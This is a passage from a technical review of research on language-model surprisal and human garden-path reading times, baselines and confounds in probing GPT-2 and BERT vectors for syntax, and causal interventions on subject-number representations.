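According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed, the time a reader takes to read a word increases in proportion to the word's surprisal. If surprisal fully explains reading time, each bit should add the same number of milliseconds in easy and difficult sentences. A researcher can estimate this rate from ordinary text and use it to predict the delay in a garden-path sentence. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) did this with LSTMs. Surprisal correctly predicted that readers would slow down, but it greatly underestimated the delay and did not predict which constructions would be hardest.

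Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, repeated the test with 2,000 English speakers and seven constructions. Each participant read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones, pressing a key to reveal each word. In the ordinary sentences, each extra bit of surprisal from GPT-2 small added about 1.1 milliseconds of reading time at the word itself, 1.1 at the next word, and less than 1 at each of the following two words.

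Delays were generally largest one word after the ambiguity was resolved. These are the results for the three classic garden-path constructions:

| Example | Version without the ambiguity | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
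| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

For the "fed" sentences, GPT-2's surprisal predicted a delay of 7 milliseconds. Its predictions for the three constructions were too similar to tell apart, although readers' actual delays differed widely. For the "found" sentences, the actual delay was about 10 times the prediction. Assuming a longer delay per bit of surprisal would therefore not correct the predictions, because each construction would need a different rate. GPT-2 also explained at best about half of the reliable differences between individual sentences of the same type.

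GPT-2 may give the correct analysis more probability than readers do. Readers may also have to rebuild their analysis of the sentence, which takes time no matter how probable the word was, or reading time may depend on something other than a word's surprisal. Only the first explanation would mean that GPT-2's structural expectations differ from people's, and even then they need not be worse, since GPT-2 would be favouring the correct analysis.

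Sentences with a grammatical error, such as "the doctors stops working", provide some evidence that rebuilding a sentence's structure takes readers extra time. The verb is improbable, but readers have no correct analysis to find. The delay was 57 milliseconds, much less than in the "attacked" sentences on which Huang and colleagues had modelled these items. They note that the delay may also have been shorter because readers dismissed the error as a typo.

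Readers didn't always rebuild the sentence correctly either. They answered questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44 percent of the time for the "fed" construction and 37 percent for the "attacked" one. Many readers never found the right analysis, so the delay can't simply be the time it takes to find it.

### Giving syntax more weight

If GPT-2's predictions are the problem, a model that gives more weight to structure should do better. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) tested this with LSTMs trained both to predict the next word and to label the current word with a supertag, a detailed grammatical category that specifies what a word combines with. For example, a verb that takes an object has a different supertag from one that doesn't.

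To estimate the next word's supertag c, they went through every possible next word and added up the results:

P(c | prefix) = Σ P(c | prefix, w) · P(w | prefix), over all words w

Once the next word arrives, its supertag may still be uncertain, since "gathered" might or might not take an object. Their syntactic surprisal allows for this by averaging over the possibilities:

syntactic surprisal(w) = −log Σ P(c | prefix, w) · P(c | prefix), over all supertags c

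If a verb's supertag had a probability of 0.05 before the verb appeared and is certain afterwards, the syntactic surprisal is 4.3 bits. A rare noun in a place where any noun would fit has high ordinary surprisal but low syntactic surprisal. In ordinary sentences, syntactic surprisal did not correlate significantly with word frequency.

Arehalli and colleagues used reading times from the same 2,000-person benchmark and fitted a separate rate, in milliseconds per bit, for syntactic surprisal. This typically raised the predicted garden-path delays by only a few milliseconds, leaving them about ten times too small. The increase suggests that structure affects readers more than it affects these networks' predictions, though not nearly enough to explain the delays. Because the category probabilities come from the predicted words, the measure can't detect structural expectations that a vector contains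 but those predictions don't reflect.

Another approach is to replace the language model with a parser. In *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators*, Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022) built a left-corner parser that keeps several possible structures in memory and adds up their probabilities to get the surprisal of each word. Its surprisal predicted reading times as well as, and often better than, surprisal from neural language models trained on far more data. The parser also includes rules for word forms and information about who does what to whom, so its success can't be credited to phrase structure alone.

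Larger GPT-2 models again predicted reading times less accurately. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because large models rely more on patterns of particular words and less on structure, but the models' superhuman memory could also explain it. A model's fit to reading times therefore doesn't measure how much structure its vectors contain.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, asked whether language models keep too many analyses open at once. A reader who has settled on one analysis of "the girl fed the lamb" should find "remained" much harder than a model that still gives some probability to another. Researchers can't easily limit the number of analyses in GPT-2, so Timkey and colleagues used RNNGs, which compute

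P(w | prefix) = Σ P(w | s, prefix) · P(s | prefix), over the parses s still in memory

They varied the number of parses kept after each word from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses produced longer predicted delays, but these were still far shorter than the human ones, even when they forced the model into the misreading by deleting every parse compatible with the correct analysis. This is strong evidence against the idea that models underestimate the delays only because they consider more possibilities than people do. However, the experiment used RNNGs, and nobody has been able to run it on GPT-2.

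### Reading on and going back

Key-press times combine everything a reader does at a word into one number. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark. This let them separate the occasions when readers looked back from those when they moved on. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values, including sets from all four sizes of GPT-2.

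The table shows the average effect of the ambiguity in the three classic constructions, measured at the word that resolves it:

| Measure | Readers | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving on | +17 ms | +12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Rate of looking back | +92% | +8% (Pythia) |
| Time until passing the word, after looking back | +313 ms | +29 ms (RNNG) |

GPT-2's surprisal predicted roughly the right delay when readers kept moving forward through the sentence, but every model predicted the delay badly when readers went back to earlier words. Larger models, and those trained on more data, predicted smaller garden-path effects, so better next-word prediction is unlikely to bring the models' predictions in line with human reading times.

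The failure remains even if each bit of surprisal doesn't add the same amount of reading time. The researchers compared words in ordinary and garden-path sentences that had equal surprisal in GPT-2. For words with 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back from the following word took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. A formula based only on GPT-2's surprisal can't produce both averages.

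A constant slowdown per bit of surprisal would also require impossible surprisal values. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the garden-path sentences would need about 34 bits more surprisal than the clear versions to produce even the low end of the delay observed at the following word. The highest surprisal of any test word in the model with that rate was 25 bits.

This favours the view that readers sometimes need extra time when an analysis fails, while GPT-2's word predictions are otherwise fairly similar to readers' expectations. The evidence for that similarity is weaker than the evidence for the extra time. Readers who moved on may have been those who had never settled on the wrong analysis, or who hadn't noticed the problem. The 17-millisecond estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 6 to 27 milliseconds. In sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserves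 further investigation", the delay at the word after "deserves" was 33 milliseconds even when readers kept going, three times GPT-2's prediction.

### Surprisal as a change of belief

Supporters of surprisal theory have a reason for expecting it to cover these cases. Imagine a reader who assigns a probability to every complete analysis T of the sentence, including the words still to come. A new word w rules out the analyses that don't contain it, and the probabilities of the others all rise by the same factor, 1 / P(w | prefix). The standard measure of how much the reader's beliefs have changed is then

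Σ P(T | prefix, w) · log₂ [P(T | prefix, w) / P(T | prefix)] = −log₂ P(w | prefix)

which is the word's surprisal. On this account, giving up a wrong analysis is just a large change of belief, with no separate process of repair. But the calculation counts changes in beliefs about words as well as structure. An unusual noun in an expected position produces a large change, nearly all of it about vocabulary.

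*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) therefore proposes that garden-path difficulty comes from changes in beliefs about syntax, which it connects to reanalysis. Applying the measure above to only the syntactic part of the same beliefs can never give a value larger than the word's surprisal. To explain longer delays, each bit of syntactic change would have to take more time than a bit of surprisal does, or readers' beliefs would have to differ from the model's. Arehalli and colleagues found that giving syntax its own time per bit isn't enough when that rate is estimated from ordinary sentences and the category predictions come from an LSTM.

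*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues the opposite, that a neural language model's surprisal can account for the delays. One such model is enough to refute the claim that surprisal could never explain them, though GPT-2's surprisal would still fall short. To be a convincing model of human readers, such a model would also have to predict reading times in ordinary sentences and explain why surprisal works so much better when people read on than when they go back.

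## Baselines and confounds in probing results

A good probe score shows that something in GPT-2's vectors correlates with upcoming structure. This could be the current word's class, its position in the sentence or its meaning, and a large enough probe can also memorise the answers. Researchers use baselines to separate these possibilities, but the choice depends on what a probe can measure.

### The limit set by the prefix

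GPT-2 computes each vector from the prefix alone, so the vector can't contain information about later words that the prefix lacks. In terms of mutual information,

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; prefix)

where h is the vector and Y is an upcoming property, such as the class of the word after next. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds because a calculation can keep or lose information about Y but can't create any. If "the dog bit the" leaves open whether an adjective or a noun comes next, no layer of GPT-2 can settle the matter.

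Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, extend the argument by noting that two different contexts almost never produce exactly the same vector. In principle, someone could therefore recover the whole context from the vector, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. A perfect probe would then do equally well with any layer that takes in the whole prefix, even in an untrained network, and its score would measure how predictable the language is rather than any property of the model.

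Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared vectors from a multilingual BERT with static vectors in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's class was 3.61 bits. Static vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's to 0.23. In six of the languages, the static vectors did as well as BERT's or better. A perfect probe would never do better with the static vector, because a BERT vector identifies its word and so contains everything the static vector does. The probes had too little training data to extract it.

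Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weak one underestimates the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that the total amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. They therefore measure what a chosen family V of probes can extract:

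H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average surprisal of the correct label that any probe in V can reach

By this measure, a layer can make information more usable without adding any. A probe's score shows how accessible the information is to one kind of function, so anyone claiming that GPT-2's vectors encode upcoming structure has to specify the kind of probe. Linear probes are a natural choice for GPT-2's last layer, since the model's final step is linear apart from the rescaling and the softmax.

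### What the current word already predicts

Grammar makes neighbouring words depend on each other. Imagine a text with only articles, nouns and verbs, in which 100 pairs of neighbours are distributed like this:

| Current word | Article next | Noun next | Verb next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Noun | 8 | 4 | 28 | 40 |
| Verb | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

A probe that always predicts "noun" is right 40 percent of the time. A probe given the current word's class can predict a noun after an article, a verb after a noun and an article after a verb, which is right in 30 + 28 + 22 = 80 percent of cases. A vector that contained only the current word's class would therefore double the probe's accuracy.

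The effect also extends to the word after next. If each class depends only on the one before it, an article is followed by a noun and then, in 28 cases out of 40, by a verb, so guessing a verb two words after an article is right 70 percent of the time. The best guess two words after a noun is right 53.3 percent of the time, and the best guess two words after a verb is right 76.7 percent of the time. Overall accuracy two words ahead is 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 53.3 + 0.3 × 76.7 ≈ 65 percent, still far above 40 percent.

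The current word's class is also easy to predict from the word itself. According to lecture slides by Tsvetkov (2022), giving each word its most frequent class is 92.34 percent accurate on *Wall Street Journal* text. A probe can therefore make most of these predictions correctly from any vector that identifies the current word.

The obvious remedy is to subtract the score of a probe that gets only a static vector, but this can mislead. Suppose a contextual vector contained only the facts about "left" that the word alone doesn't reveal. A probe on that vector would do worse than one on the static vector, and the subtraction would give a negative result even though the context had added something. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the static vector to both probes:

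added information = score([static, contextual]) − score([static, 0])

Here 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the contextual vector. This method, called conditional probing, changed the comparison between layers. In ELMo, an older model that reads in both directions, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about word class in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from the word's own properties becoming harder to extract. A flat accuracy curve can also hide changes of this kind. In the German word-class probe, accuracy hardly changed across Llama's layers, but context could have contributed more while the word itself contributed less.

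The words just before the current one can also confound probing results. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector. At the best layers, the probes identified the previous word 51 percent of the time and the next word 62 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent or less for BERT's static vectors. BERT's input includes the next word, so the 62 percent figure doesn't show anticipation. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) reports that the original GPT also spreads information about surrounding words across its vectors.

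A probe might therefore recover the last two or three words from a vector and learn the grammar from those. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that the usual baselines can't rule it out, because none is known to contain the same information about neighbouring words, in the same form, as the vectors being probed. For GPT-2, a more direct test would add the static vectors of the last few words to the baseline. Any gain over that baseline would have to come from earlier words or from combinations of the recent ones that the probe can't work out itself. The context-only hypothesis is an objection to the claim that a vector encodes a parse state, but not to the narrower claim that the next word's class is accessible.

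### Position, length and distance

Sentences tend to open phrases early and close them late, so word position and sentence length both give some information about syntactic structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a baseline that ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, made from the links most common at that length in the training data. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others. On ordinary sentences, the structural probe's predictions from BERT's vectors had a correlation with true tree distances only 0.078 higher than the baseline's.

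However, a sentence's length is information about the future, because a reader learns it only at the end. A fair baseline for upcoming structure would use the number of words since the sentence began. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used another control in a study of models' reasoning, where a vector's position in the chain of steps predicted the label. It shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position and trained a second set of probes on the result. These probes could still learn from position, but not from anything else relevant to the label. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions. For sentences, a researcher could shuffle the next-word classes among words at the same position, so that the fourth word of one sentence might get the class from the fourth word of another.

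*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that structural probes are also biased toward linking words that are close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For very deeply nested links, the trained probe did no better than distances between the raw vectors. Because ordinary text contains many short, easy links, an average score can hide these failures, so researchers should report scores separately for each distance. The predictability of the linked words, by contrast, had little effect on accuracy.

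### Memorised labels

A probe with many weights can learn a list of words and their labels and use the vector only to look up the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this ability. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising the tags. They then calculated

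selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was much better at memorising than the linear one but no better at grammar. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights each made it more selective for some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help. The German word-class probe and Eisape and colleagues' MAP also have hidden layers, so they could be memorising too.

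High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe has memorised a label for each word, but the probe could still be using position or meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, therefore goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the vectors genuinely encode the property.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for giving "love" only one label, though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. They see no reason to favour probes that are bad at memorising, since knowing a language partly requires memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model and scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the study. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, and it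 questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

When a probe predicts the next word's class, some of what it can memorise is real grammar. It can learn word by word that nouns follow "the" and that objects follow "bit". The control task measures how much the probe could memorise in this way, but not how much of its real score depends on memorisation. A researcher can test that by replacing each word's vector with an arbitrary one that is the same wherever the word occurs, then retraining the probe.

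Node counts are numbers, so they need a version of selectivity based on errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

error reduction = 1 − error on the real values / error on the shuffled values

A value of 0 means the probe did no better than with shuffled values, and 1 means it made no errors. But shuffling all the values breaks the link between a word and its label, so the probe can't memorise anything that would help on new text. To test memorisation, a researcher would have to give each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random node count.

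### Meaning in place of syntax

In "the dog bit the vet", a probe might link "dog" to "bit" because dogs bite. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences full of invented words with normal English endings, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". With a probe trained to recover the links in the syntax tree, the average score across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by 15.4 percentage points. With the structural probe, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances for GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from a baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

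This doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks syntax. The invented words were unfamiliar to the model as well as meaningless, and the researchers note that the probes may be at fault, since they were trained only on ordinary sentences.

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by using real words and training the probes on nonsense too. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with words that occurred elsewhere with the same word class, the same type of link to their head and the same types of dependents. For example, "The Dutch publishing group" became "a Dutch snaking group".

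The study tested linear probes on four models, mainly RoBERTa. One probe identified the smallest phrase containing two given words, another identified a word's position in its phrase, and a set of three reconstructed the whole tree. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa when training and test sentences had the same share of replaced words. For the whole tree, the score combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of real phrases that the probes found.

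| Task | Original text | One third replaced | Two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 82.8 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Place in the phrase | 96.0 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| Whole tree | 82.6 | 77.8 | 72.8 |

RoBERTa and an untrained BERT both did worse on the nonsense sentences, so RoBERTa's lead hardly changed on the first two tasks. On whole trees, the lead shrank from 31.2 points to 28.1. Most of what the probes recovered therefore doesn't depend on the words making sense together. The drop in raw scores is hard to interpret because some replacements also broke the grammar, as in a sentence that begins "Tata Helpern s chairman".

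None of the four models was GPT-2, and all of them can use words on both sides of a given word. Arps and colleagues also chose replacements in a way that makes their text unsuitable for testing anticipation. If "bit" has an object, its replacement must be a word that had an object elsewhere, so the replacement itself is evidence of what comes next. A test for GPT-2 would need replacements chosen using only the structure of the prefix.

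### A few very large entries

Some comparisons use the distance between two vectors without training a probe, and a few very large entries can dominate the result. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first entries match.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that three of the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's final-layer word vectors accounted for about 97 percent of the average similarity between randomly chosen words. Without those three, the similarities explained only 23 percent of the variation in the original similarities. Yet setting the three entries to zero barely changed GPT-2's word predictions. Entries like these responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a researcher comparing distances between vectors could mistake a difference in punctuation or position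 for one in syntax.

The remedy is to standardise each entry:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the entry's mean and standard deviation over a large text. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this made the vectors' similarities agree better with people's judgements of word similarity, including in GPT-2's last layer. Subtracting the mean alone didn't fix the last layer, because the large entries also vary a great deal. Jurayj and colleagues had subtracted the mean before computing cosine similarities for their garden-path sentences, and the results varied widely from sentence to sentence. Their Manhattan distances were more consistent, although large entries still count for more in those too.

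Structural probes and regressions can both learn to ignore vector entries that have large values but matter little. However, ridge regression penalises large weights, and an entry with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Unless the entries are standardised, the penalty therefore favours the ones that matter least.

### Errors in the labels

When an automatic parser produces the labels, its errors count as correct answers. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe can't be expected to score above 95 percent. Systematic errors do more harm. If the parser attaches every "with" phrase to the nearest noun, a probe can match those labels by recognizing the word "with", and its score will be mistaken for evidence of syntax. A parser built on a language model might also make some of the same mistakes as GPT-2, which would make the vectors look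 better than they are. Training on automatic labels is reasonable when hand-made ones are scarce, but the test should use human-annotated sentences, such as those in the treebank behind *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*.

Hand-made test sets can be biased too. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) found that trained and untrained networks often get similar scores on standard probing tasks largely because a simple shortcut can solve some of the examples. When the researchers removed those examples, even simple probes showed a significant difference between the two kinds of network.

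### Baselines in order

A probe can test whether GPT-2's vector at word t predicts a hand-built measure k words later, such as the number of open nodes at word t + 3. Each baseline below rules out a simpler explanation for a successful prediction.

| Baseline | What it shows if GPT-2 adds to it |
|---|---|
| The measure's average | The vectors predict the target to some extent |
| Hand-built measures at word t | They contain more than the current structure |
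| Transition probabilities from a corpus | They contain more than the usual sequence of structures |
| An arbitrary vector per word | They contain more than each word's typical continuation |
| A static vector | Context matters |
| An untrained GPT-2 | What GPT-2 learned about using context matters |

Each new baseline should join the earlier ones in the regression instead of replacing them, as in conditional probing. The trained GPT-2's vector comes last. The score is the share of variance explained in text that the regression hasn't seen:

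R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Always predicting ȳ gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. The variance that GPT-2 adds is

ΔR² = R²(all baselines and GPT-2) − R²(all baselines)

If the baselines score 0.35 and GPT-2's vector raises the score to 0.41, only the 0.06 gain is evidence of learned context. Reporting 0.41 alone would make the result look nearly seven times as large.

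Because measures taken from a finished tree contain information about later words, the hand-built ones should come from a parser that has received only the prefix. The transition probabilities then give an expected value for the target:

E(m at t + k) = Σ m · P(m at t + k | current structure), over all values m

This can improve on the raw measures because the relation isn't always linear. For example, counts of 1 and 5 might both tend to lead to 3.

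Giving each word an arbitrary vector lets the regression memorise what tends to follow common words, but treats "dog" and "cat" as unrelated. Static vectors place similar words close together, so the regression can also make good predictions about what follows rare words. In Hao and Kaiser's study of English verbs, replacing static vectors with GPT-2's accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement. The study didn't include an untrained GPT-2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of that fifth depends on GPT-2's training.

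An untrained network is a strong baseline because its random layers still mix information from different words, and a probe can often untangle the mixture. With Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, an untrained version of ELMo reached 96.3 percent accuracy on word classes, compared with 96.6 percent for the second contextual layer of the trained version. However, selectivity was much lower for the untrained version, at 20.6 against 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words. Limiting the probe can also make the effect of training clearer. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), probes that could use only a few directions in the vectors did considerably worse with an untrained BERT than with a trained one.

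The best version of this baseline for GPT-2 would keep the trained starting vectors and randomise only the layers, as Arps and colleagues did with BERT. This would isolate what the layers learned. Random networks differ from one another, so the researcher should average the results over several.

### 768 numbers against seven

A GPT-2 vector has 768 entries, while a set of hand-built measures might have seven. This gives GPT-2 a large advantage on the data used to fit the regression. With the 5,113 words of Goldstein and colleagues' podcast, 768 irrelevant entries would explain about 15 percent of the variance by chance (768 / 5,112), and seven would explain about 0.1 percent.

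Weights fitted to chance patterns make predictions on new text worse, which puts the longer vector at a disadvantage. Without a penalty, those 768 entries would give an R² of about −0.18 if they were normally distributed. Testing on new text removes the longer vector's unfair advantage, provided that the split keeps neighbouring words together, but it can also hide real information in that vector.

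Ridge regression reduces this handicap. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which looks for words' base forms and endings in recent language models, uses a ridge penalty in its linear probes. When the regression also includes seven hand-built measures, one penalty for everything is a poor compromise. A value of λ large enough to restrain 768 weights may shrink the seven useful ones almost to nothing, and GPT-2 would then get credit for what they could have explained. The researcher can avoid this with separate penalties:

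Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁ · Σ(hand-built weights)² + λ₂ · Σ(GPT-2 weights)²

and choose both values of λ on the training data.

Another approach is to shorten the long vector. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (2026), a study of brain responses to a story, reduces vectors of 1,152 entries to 128 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and also uses three single-number features, including surprisal. Principal component analysis uses no labels, so the components aren't fitted to the target. But the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that encode syntax, and if the entries aren't standardised, the few huge ones in GPT-2's vectors could dominate the first components.

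Cutting GPT-2's vector to seven components would match the hand-built measures in size but might discard most of the syntax. A probe could instead learn the seven most useful directions from the labels. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when they restricted it to ten directions. But finding seven directions among 768 entries still means fitting thousands of weights, many more than a linear probe needs for seven hand-built measures.

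The zeros in conditional probing don't fully solve the problem either. They give the two probes the same number of weights, but a weight multiplied by zero does nothing. Vectors that are the same length without padding make a better control. GPT-2's own starting vectors, an arbitrary vector for each word, and the output of an untrained GPT-2 can all have 768 entries. If a probe on the trained vector clearly does better than probes on all of these, with the same penalty and training data, the vector's length can't explain the gain.

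## Whether the model uses the structure that probes find

A probe can find sentence structure in a vector even if nothing later in the model uses it. Suppose one entry of a vector is high when the subject is plural, and another is high inside a relative clause. Suppose also that the later layers compute the next-word probabilities from the plural entry alone. A probe could still identify relative clauses perfectly from the other entry, but changing that entry would not affect the model's predictions. Unused information is probably common, since probes recover a good deal of grammar even from untrained networks.

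To test whether the model uses the structure that probes find, researchers change a vector partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new predictions with the old ones.

### Removing, reversing and swapping

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, write the change as

h̃ = h − α · Σ λ_j b_j

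Each b_j is a direction that a linear probe uses to separate singular from plural subjects, and λ_j is how far the vector h extends along it. Each probe after the first was trained on the vectors with the earlier probes' directions removed, so that it would find a new direction. Setting α to 1 removes the information that these probes use. Setting it to 2 reverses the vector's components along these directions, which should make it encode the opposite grammatical number. If h is (3, 5) and only the first entry encodes grammatical number, α = 1 gives (0, 5) and α = 2 gives (−3, 5).

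If a model chooses between "is" and "are" using only this information, removing it should lower accuracy to about 50 percent, and reversing it should lower accuracy to nearly zero. Reversal gives more convincing evidence that the model uses the information, because almost any damage can push accuracy towards chance, but random damage is unlikely to make a model consistently choose the wrong verb.

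Swapping doesn't require a probe. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", then copies the values of one component from the "keys" run into the "key" run. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measure the model's preference as G, the average of log[p(is) / p(are)], and define

necessity = (G_key − G_averaged) / G_key

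sufficiency = (G_key − G_swapped) / (G_key − G_keys)

G_averaged is the preference after replacing the component's values with their average over many sentences. Suppose G is 3 for "key" and −3 for "keys". A component is fully necessary if averaging reduces the 3 to 0. If swapping reduces the 3 only to 0, halfway to −3, the component is 50 percent sufficient.

An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the model may store the same information elsewhere or in a form that linear probes can't detect. Even an intervention that works may have changed something else, so researchers also edit random directions and check predictions that the edit shouldn't affect. When Hao and Linzen edited words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, BERT predicted those words just as well as before. Editing random directions instead raised its perplexity, a measure of how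 badly a model predicts words, about 53-fold.

### Probe accuracy and tests of grammar

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, took a less direct approach, comparing 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters without intervening on any of them. Twenty-one were left-to-right models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Probe accuracy did not predict grammar scores.

The grammar scores come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

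They trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, a version of it that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that identifies each word's head. For each model, they chose the layer where the structural probe worked best and the layer where the head-word probe worked best, and used the structural probe's layer for the rotated probe too. They then fitted a regression across the 32 models to predict the BLiMP score from the probe's accuracy on BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

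| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a 10-point increase in probe accuracy is associated with a 1.3-point increase on BLiMP. None of the slopes is significant.

When Agarwal and colleagues analysed each phenomenon separately, they found a significant relation only for words like "himself" and "themselves", which have to match the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because the accuracy of a control probe significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms. They had trained the control probe to predict distances between static GloVe vectors, a task designed to involve no syntax.

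They also looked at the link that decides a pair, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of four difficult sets, for most models, either the probe found this link and the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60 percent of cases. Chance alone would produce similar figures. If a probe finds the link 60 percent of the time and the model is right 70 percent of the time, and the two are unrelated, one will succeed where the other fails in 46 percent of cases.

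The regressions are less conclusive than they look. The sample is only 32 models, and it is effectively smaller because many of them come from the same families. Most of the models also scored within a few points of each other on BLiMP. The p-value for the structural probe implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, so the true relation could be more than twice as strong as the estimate. The layer where a probe works best also may not be the one that matters most for the model's predictions.

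Comparing models also can't establish whether any one of them uses the syntax it encodes. Every model could depend entirely on an encoded tree, and there could still be no correlation if probe accuracy varied for other reasons, such as how much of the tree each model stores in a linear form. The result does show that a probe score is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a related mismatch for probes that detect whether a sentence is grammatical. On pairs of sentences, scores read from the vectors were up to 13.4 points less accurate than the models' own probabilities. The gap was largest in small models. In some larger models, the scores read from the vectors were more accurate, by up to 6.9 points.

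### Getting the subject's number to the verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to choose a plural verb to agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. Agreement is the clearest case in which an earlier word constrains a later one across the words between them, and researchers can measure it by comparing two verb forms. It is also a favourable case, since accuracy scores in the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed tended to be higher for agreement than for most other kinds of syntax.

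In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses relative clause boundaries to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause, so it agrees with "skater". They trained a series of eight linear probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then edited the vector at the missing verb so that all eight probes placed it inside the clause. If BERT uses the boundary, this should make it choose a verb that agrees with "officers" instead. To keep the probes from learning grammatical number, they trained the probes on past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects.

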